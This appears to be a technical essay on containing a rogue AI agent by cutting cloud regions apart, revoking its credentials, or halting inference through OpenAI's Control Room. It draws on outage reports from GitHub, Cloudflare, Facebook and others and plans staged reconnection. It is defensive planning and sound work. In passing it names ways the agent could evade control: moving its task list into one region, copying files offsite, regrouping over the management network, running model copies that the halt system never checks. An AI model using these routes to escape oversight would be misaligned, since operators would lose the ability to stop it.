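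At 22:52 UTC on October 21, engineers were replacing faulty optical equipment when the East Coast data centre lost its connection to GitHub's network hub. They restored it in 43 seconds, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018). By then, the Orchestrator nodes on the West Coast and in the cloud had formed a quorum and begun promoting West Coast databases to primary. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications started sending writes to the new primaries.

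GitHub's old primaries on the East Coast had accepted a few seconds of writes that never reached the West Coast, including 954 on one of the busiest databases. Each coast now held writes that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't safely switch back.

GitHub's engineers needed about ten minutes to work out that many databases were arranged in an unexpected way. By the time they were planning a repair, the West Coast databases had accepted nearly 40 minutes of new writes. They decided to keep all of those writes, even though the site would be slow because applications on the East Coast now had to send each write across the country. They also paused building customers' web pages and sending notifications to other companies' software.

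GitHub had to restore databases of up to several terabytes from backups and then let them catch up. All the primaries were back on the East Coast by 11:12 the next morning, but dozens of copies were still hours behind, and users who reached one saw old information. GitHub then had to work through more than five million delayed notifications, about 200,000 of which expired and were dropped. It declared the incident over at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break in the network.

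Orchestrator's vote worked correctly, since only the side with a quorum promoted anything. The damage came from the database layer below, where a primary that had lost the vote could keep accepting writes. An agent that kept its records in an ordinary database under a voting manager would have the same arrangement, and its operator could not tell from the manager's votes whether the database would stop.

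Separating all three of GitHub's sites from one another would probably have caused its customers less trouble. No group of Orchestrator nodes would have had a majority, so none could have promoted a West Coast database. The East Coast primaries would have kept accepting writes despite the loss of quorum.

After its outage, GitHub planned to stop Orchestrator from moving a primary database to another region. Companies often change their settings after an outage, so an operator can't rely on an old incident report to predict what the same system would do now.

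### Cloudflare's partly failed switch

Two years later, a fault inside one data centre stopped an etcd cluster that had lost none of its members. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used etcd to coordinate the databases behind its customer dashboard and its API, the interface customers' programs use to change their settings. *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, by Lianza and Snook, describes the incident.

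At 14:43 UTC on November 2, 2020, a network switch began to drop some of the traffic it received while still appearing to work. If it had failed completely, a second switch would have taken over. The etcd cluster had three nodes. Node 1 could no longer reach the leader, node 3, but node 2 could reach both.

Node 1 received no messages from a leader, so it called an election and voted for itself. Node 2 voted for node 3. Node 1 still couldn't reach a leader, so it kept calling elections. An etcd cluster can't accept writes during an election, and the elections continued until the switch recovered by itself six minutes after the fault began.

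The databases were healthy, but two groups of them could no longer record this in etcd. Cloudflare's management software therefore treated their primaries as failed and promoted replacements. No data was lost, but a defect forced the software to rebuild every other copy from scratch after a promotion. One of the two groups handled logins and needed its copies to work properly. At the worst moments, a quarter of API requests failed, and the dashboard was as much as 80 times slower than normal. Service recovered only when the first copy was ready, so a six-minute fault led to an incident of six hours and 33 minutes.

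The websites that Cloudflare serves were unaffected. Its global network kept running on its existing settings, as machines that were already running did during the AWS outage of October 2025.

An operator shouldn't expect to reproduce the stop, because the pre-vote rule would have kept node 1 from starting its elections, and the cluster would have kept accepting writes through nodes 2 and 3. Apache Kafka's developers noted, when they proposed the rule for their own system, that a partial partition in a larger group can also make leadership pass back and forth between two servers. Developers are removing the weaknesses that cause these stalls, but a group with no majority has to stop however good its software is.

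During Cloudflare's incident, the management software above etcd started replacing databases when etcd stopped accepting writes. If an operator deliberately freezes a coordination service, other programs may also treat the freeze as a failure and start making changes.

Partial partitions have caused outages at Google, AWS and Lyft, according to Alkhatib and colleagues. In an early version of B4, the network that joins Google's data centres, the main controller and its standby lost contact with each other while both could still reach the switches. The standby took over, leaving the network with two active controllers.

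### From accidents to a planned three-way cut

None of these outages resembles the one the operator has in mind, which would separate every region from every other for hours. GitHub lost one site for less than a minute, and Cloudflare had one faulty switch.

Only 1% of the failures in the bug trackers needed two partitions, but that may be because multi-way cuts are rare rather than because systems handle them well. Few customers have been through one, so few could have reported what went wrong. NEAT's tests mostly made a single split and then sent requests to the two sides, so they rarely covered multi-way cuts either.

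A multi-way cut is also hard to make all at once. An operator might disconnect Virginia from Ireland, then Ireland from Oregon, and finally Virginia from Oregon. After the first step, Oregon can still reach both of the others, which is a partial partition. After the second, Ireland is alone and the other two regions have a majority. The databases therefore pass through two of the states that caused the failures in the Waterloo studies before all three regions are isolated, as the operator wants.

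How much happens before the regions are fully isolated from each other depends on how quickly the links are cut. If all three links went down within a fraction of a second, followers in an etcd group with default settings would have no time to call an election. GitHub's software needed less than 43 seconds to begin promoting new primaries. If an operator took a minute to cut the three links, a system like GitHub's could promote a second primary after the old one's site was isolated and then lose the last link. Both primaries would keep accepting writes until the links were restored, and somebody would have to reconcile hours of conflicting records instead of a few seconds' worth.

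A provider could find many of these problems in advance at little cost. Alquraan and colleagues found that three machines were enough to reproduce 83% of the failures they studied and five were enough for all of them, and they note that the five can be virtual machines on one physical computer. An engineer could set up a database with the same version, settings and voters as the real one, cut all the links and try to write from every part. The same test could show what happens when one link stays up or the cuts come a minute apart.

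A test on five virtual machines wouldn't reveal which of a provider's other services depend on the database being tested. *Worth Reading* (2023), a commentary on another Cloudflare outage, argues that growing systems collect hidden and circular dependencies, and that only a full disaster-recovery test reveals them. To fully test a cut between regions, a provider would have to disconnect regions that are serving customers.

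## Carrying out a deliberate isolation and reconnecting afterwards

Even a provider that has rehearsed the cut can do things in the wrong order. Anything the staff want to delete or forbid has to be recorded before the links go down, because a control plane without quorum can't record requests from either the agent or the operator.

### Orders that no longer take effect

AWS checks every request against a customer's permissions. It keeps the master copy of these permissions in Northern Virginia for all its commercial regions, and each region works from its own read-only copy. AWS says that when regions lose contact, customers may be unable to add, change or remove permissions, and a region's copy may lack very recent changes. But long-term access keys keep working indefinitely, and customers can get new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours.

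If the operator cuts the links before revoking the agent's key, the revocation changes only the master copy. In Ireland, where the agent has 80 machines, the local copy still lists the key as valid, so the agent can use the key to rent another.

An order to shut machines down might not work either. In the October 2025 outage, AWS couldn't change the state of virtual machines on servers with expired leases until it had replaced those leases, so an order to stop the agent's machines would probably have had to wait.

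Deleting stored files can be just as difficult. AWS's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* notes that creating or deleting a bucket, the container that holds a customer's files, depends on Northern Virginia, wherever the bucket is, so staff in Ireland couldn't delete the agent's bucket during the cut.

The same design helps an operator who revokes the agent's access before cutting the links. According to AWS's *Appendix A*, existing permissions and account-wide policies stay in force when their control planes fail, and this applies to denials as well as grants. If a rule denying the agent all access reaches Ireland before the cut, it should hold there until the links return. Even an agent that had stolen an administrator's login in Ireland couldn't remove the rule, because the change would have to go through Virginia.

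### The order of work

1. Map the voters, witnesses and control planes that the workload uses. Staff need to do this in advance, because the tools that show the layout may fail after the cut.
2. Order the agent's machines to stop, revoke its credentials and block new rentals while the control planes can still record the orders.
3. Check from inside each region that the orders took effect there.
4. Cut all the chosen links together, so that no group has time to drop its missing voters or promote a second primary.
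5. Try to write from every region, to find groups that still have a quorum.
6. Remove what remains of the workload, and only then reconnect.

The map has to include the permission systems themselves. AWS groups its regions into "partitions", which here means separate families of regions, not network breaks. AWS's *Partitions* describes one each for the commercial, Chinese and US government regions. Revoking a key in the commercial partition does not affect an account that the agent holds in another.

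A screen in Virginia may show the key as deleted before the change has reached Ireland, so a better test is to try the key from a machine in Ireland and see whether AWS refuses it. Staff should also test any temporary credentials that the agent already holds.

But revoking the key also warns the agent. While staff are checking, the agent could move its task list into a single region or copy its files to another company's machines. The operator could set a time limit of, say, five minutes, cut the links when it expires, and send people to the machines in any region that hasn't confirmed the revocation.

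Cutting the links at the same time is difficult if the commands travel over those same links. Once Ireland is isolated, commands may not be able to reach its routers. Staff can instead load the change onto every router beforehand and schedule it to take effect at the same moment. They could also set the routers to undo the change after six hours in case nobody can reach them, but then the links would come back even if nobody had dealt with the agent.

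The provider also has to decide how much public internet traffic to block. Disconnecting its private fibre and blocking traffic between its regions' addresses is probably enough to separate the voters of a managed database such as Spanner. But if the agent runs its own voters, they could still pass messages through a machine at another company. To prevent that, the provider would have to take all the agent's machines off the internet, or whole regions if it can't find them all.

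After the cut, staff have to test every region, because a failed write in one isn't enough evidence. An accident at Google in June 2019 shows why. Faulty automation shut down the programs that control Google's network in several places at once. The network ran without them for a few minutes and then withdrew routes, which left four regions, including Northern Virginia, unreachable.

Regional Spanner databases in Northern Virginia were unavailable for almost four hours, according to Google Cloud (2019). But nam3, the multi-region configuration with two of its five voters there, seems to have kept running. For 80 minutes, the slowest 1% of its requests took over a second longer than usual, though Google was still investigating reports of other problems. If nam3 had the same layout then as now, this is the expected result, because the three voters elsewhere would still have formed a majority.

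### When operators lose their own tools

On October 4, 2021, Facebook accidentally disconnected all its data centres from one another. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity took down every connection in the company's global backbone. A bug in an audit tool kept it from blocking the command. Facebook's domain name servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to find them. The name servers were still running, but nobody outside could reach them, according to *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* in Communications of the ACM.

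Facebook's engineers had trouble reaching their equipment too. Their normal and backup network access were both down, and losing the name servers broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even by hand (Facebook, 2021). The outage began in the late morning, Eastern time, and lasted until the evening.

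The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had a similar problem on July 8, 2022, when a configuration error crashed the core of its network. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that the network Rogers used to manage its equipment ran over the core that had failed. Staff also relied on Rogers for their phones and internet, so the company had to send them SIM cards from other carriers. Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause.

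OpenAI's outage of December 11, 2024 is closer to the operator's difficulty, because its engineers knew which program to delete but could not delete it at first. A new monitoring service had overloaded the control planes of most of the company's large Kubernetes clusters. The engineers identified it at 3:16 p.m., but removing it required the control plane, which was too busy to respond. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how they shrank clusters, blocked other requests and added capacity to regain access. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes later, and the last after more than four hours.

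An operator who froze etcd before deleting the agent's pods would be locked out in much the same way. Adding capacity wouldn't help, because the missing voting members would be on the other side of the cut.

Xona Partners advises carriers to keep the management network physically and logically separate from the network that carries customer data, and to buy backup connections from other companies. Rogers has since done both. A cloud provider planning to isolate a region needs both as well, along with phones that don't depend on its own services.

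Staff also need a way to log in. AWS recommends creating an emergency administrator account in advance, with its permissions, password and access keys already in place, and locking the credentials in a vault. Creating the account or granting it administrator rights during the emergency would require the control plane, which staff may have lost.

A management network that reaches every region is also a link between the regions. If the agent gets onto it, the agent's voters could use it to form a majority again. The provider should let only staff commands travel over it and keep customers' software off the machines that use it. A physical safe is a better place for the emergency credentials than an online vault, which a capable agent might open.

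### Halting the model directly

An AI company can also stop a model by refusing to run it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every inference job on the company's research infrastructure, including the agents OpenAI runs to train and test models.

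A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, the monitoring system can send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job requests inference, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. Stored permissions cause a delay of up to 35 seconds, as a Chinese news report explains (凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026)), and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

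Control Room also differs from a statically stable service in that if it fails, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the inference engines refuse all requests until it returns. A region cut off from Control Room should therefore stop producing model output once its stored permissions expire. This is the effect the operator wanted from quorum loss, and it comes from requiring a machine to have permission before it computes.

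However, Control Room works only on software that checks with it. OpenAI uses Control Room for research and has a separate arrangement for its public services. If the rogue agent had copied a model onto its 200 rented machines and run it with its own software, that software would not have checked with Control Room.

A company without such a system may need longer, even if it has already designed a switch for the purpose. In June 2025, Google used what it calls a "red button" to turn off a faulty part of Google Cloud around the world. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata reproduced on a status page, the button was ready about 25 minutes after the trouble began and had taken effect everywhere within 40 minutes.

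Cutting the power stops any program, but the provider may not be ready for the consequences. Meta's procedures for disasters such as hurricanes work well with a few hours' warning, and its *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes a new series of tests for power loss without warning.

| | Separating the regions | Refusing inference | Cutting power to a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Writes stop in seconds, but computation may never stop | Up to 35 seconds in OpenAI's system | Immediate once backup supplies are off too |
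| What it reaches | Groups with no majority on any side | Jobs that must ask permission | Every machine in the region |
| Harm to others | Customers whose services span regions | Little, if staff stop one job | Every customer in the region |
| Undoing it | Elections, catching up and reconciling data | Restore permission | Restart the region and repair damaged data |

Direct halting is faster and does much less damage, so an operator who can do it should try it first. Separating the regions makes more sense against copies that the halt order can't reach, provided those copies depend on a database with voters in several regions.

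### Who else loses service

A cut between regions would affect some customers much more than others. A shop with its website and database in one region might hardly notice, while a payments company that spread its voting replicas across three regions to survive a disaster would be unable to record a payment anywhere. Customers who followed the usual advice on reliability and insisted on consistent data would suffer most. The effect on hospitals and public services would depend on the same choices, so the provider should find out beforehand which of them have data that spans regions.

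Some customers inside a single region would also have trouble, because their software depends on another region without their knowing it. During the October 2025 outage in Northern Virginia, Redshift customers in every AWS region who logged in with AWS's central permissions service couldn't run queries for about an hour and a half. Call centres that use Amazon Connect in Northern Virginia had intermittent problems for more than 13 hours. Some callers got busy tones, and others connected but heard nothing.

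Losing contact with whole regions is much worse. In the 2019 Google accident, 96% of storage requests failed on average in the Los Angeles region, 79% in São Paulo and 62% in Northern Virginia. Elsewhere in the United States, fewer than 4% failed.

The Rogers outage gives an idea of the harm that could result if a provider also had to take regions off the internet. It lasted 26 hours and cut off more than 12 million customers, including institutions that handle electronic payments and the bank-transfer service Interac e-Transfer. Emergency calls to 9-1-1 failed and one person died, according to *Internal CRTC files show poor probe of Rogers outage* (Malone, 2023). Rogers is a phone and internet company, so many of its customers had no other way to call for help. A cloud provider's customers would usually still have working phones, though the service they were calling might be down.

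### Whether the harm could be worth it

Such harm may be worth accepting if an agent is copying itself faster than staff can find the copies. An outage might take a day or two to end, but an agent that escapes might do damage indefinitely. If the cut freezes the list that the agent uses to coordinate its machines, staff might gain several hours to find them.

AI systems have already broken into outside computers without anyone intending it. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system after an independent testing company mistakenly left the model with internet access. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, also mentions incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. These incidents make an emergency easier to imagine, but they don't show that cutting regions apart would help in one.

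The argument against deliberate isolation is that it is certain to do harm and may not help. Customers lose service as soon as the links go down, and some of them may be hospitals. Meanwhile, the agent's programs keep running and may be able to work without the list. The alarm might also be false.

Let *C* be the harm that the cut does to everyone else, *H* the harm that the agent would do if nobody stopped it, and *d* the amount by which the cut lowers the chance of that happening, over and above the other measures. The cut is worth making only if

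*d* × *H* > *C*

Suppose direct halting fails once in 20 attempts, and a cut would stop the agent in one in ten of those failures. If the operator must decide on the cut before knowing whether direct halting will work, *d* is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the agent would have to threaten 200 times as much harm as the outage to justify the cut. If direct halting has already failed, *d* is 0.1, and the agent would have to threaten only ten times as much. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two results is a good reason to keep the cut as a last resort.

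An operator who cuts first may make things worse. If the cut blocks an order that would have stopped the agent, *d* is negative and the cut can't be justified, however great the threatened harm.

### Reconnecting in stages

With its voters placed 2-2-1 across three regions, the agent's task list would start working again as soon as the first link came back. Before restoring any link, staff therefore have to remove the agent from both regions that link joins.

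They should also copy the data in each region before reconnecting them, because stores that overwrite conflicting entries could otherwise erase customers' records and the evidence of what the agent did. With a copy from each side, a bank could compare the two sets of withdrawals and correct the balances.

#### Elections and catching up

A replica group that stopped in every region usually elects a leader within seconds of regaining a majority. It has little to copy beyond any writes left unfinished when the regions were cut apart.

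Stores that kept writing have more to do. Suppose a store accepts new writes at a steady rate and can copy them to another region *r* times as fast. After a cut of length *T*, the time it needs to catch up is

*T* / (*r* − 1)

because new writes keep arriving while the store copies the old ones. After a six-hour cut, a store that copies four times as fast as it accepts writes catches up in two hours. If it copies only 1.2 times as fast, it needs 30 hours. The provider can shorten this by limiting new writes until the copies match.

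The work of reconnecting regions depends more on how a data store handles conflicts than on how long the regions were apart. GitHub needed most of a day to recover from a 43-second break in connectivity, while DynamoDB's global tables caught up within seven minutes of AWS restoring the missing addresses in October 2025.

Some systems don't recover by themselves. When Google's network control programs shut down in 2019, they lost their configuration, and engineers had to rebuild and redistribute it before capacity could return. In three regions, the system that manages customers' private connections had entered a protective state, and someone had to bring it out manually.

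#### Too many requests at once

Customers' software keeps retrying during a cut, and all of it may connect at the same moment when the regions reconnect. If a million programs each retry once in the first second, the service gets a million requests in that second, compared with about 1,700 a second if they spread their retries evenly over ten minutes.

The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failure, with some randomness so that programs don't retry together. Google's Service Control, which checks requests to Google Cloud, didn't use backoff in June 2025. When its tasks restarted in the largest regions, they overloaded a database they all needed. The Iowa region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, although the red button had worked within 40 minutes.

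Facebook's *More Details on Today's Outage* (2010) describes an outage in which requests kept a group of databases too busy to recover. The company had to turn off the whole site and then let people back slowly. A provider reconnecting its regions could start with a small share of customers and add more only while the databases keep up.

An operator could also decide which work goes first. During the 2025 recovery, AWS delayed less urgent Lambda jobs so that the available capacity went to requests with someone waiting for an answer. It also turned off the automation that was removing healthy load-balancing machines from service, and turned it back on only after EC2 had recovered. An operator should do the same with any program that replaces machines or promotes databases, because the program may act on information from before the cut.

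Security software can also disrupt reconnection. On July 23, 2026, a failed maintenance job at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic in and out of a region. Service had begun to recover by 11:16 a.m., OpenAI reports, when the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic caused a second round of disruptions lasting about three hours. A surge of returning customers could trigger similar protection, so staff should adjust its limits before restoring the links.

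Facebook found some of these problems by shutting down whole data centres on purpose. Directing traffic was chaotic in the first drills, and bringing a data centre back took a long time, according to Data Center Knowledge (2016). Drills like these let a provider measure how long reconnection takes before it promises customers a reconnection time.

#### Work that starts again by itself

Changes can queue up while software is paused. In early 2026 a safety mechanism at OpenAI paused some of the scheduling that assigns computers to models. Other programs kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended on March 4, all the changes ran at once and took many inference engines out of service, as OpenAI explains. Some customers' requests failed or slowed for about half an hour.

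The agent's work could restart in a similar way. Suppose staff killed its processes by hand on each of its 200 machines during the cut. The agent's entry in etcd still specifies 200 running pods, because nobody could delete it while etcd had no quorum. When the first link comes back, etcd elects a leader, the controllers detect that 200 pods are missing, and Kubernetes starts them all again.

To prevent this, staff can turn off the scheduler and the controllers in every region before they restore the link. With only etcd and the API server running, they can delete the agent's entry and search for other entries it may have created under different names. They can then turn the controllers back on, and then the scheduler.
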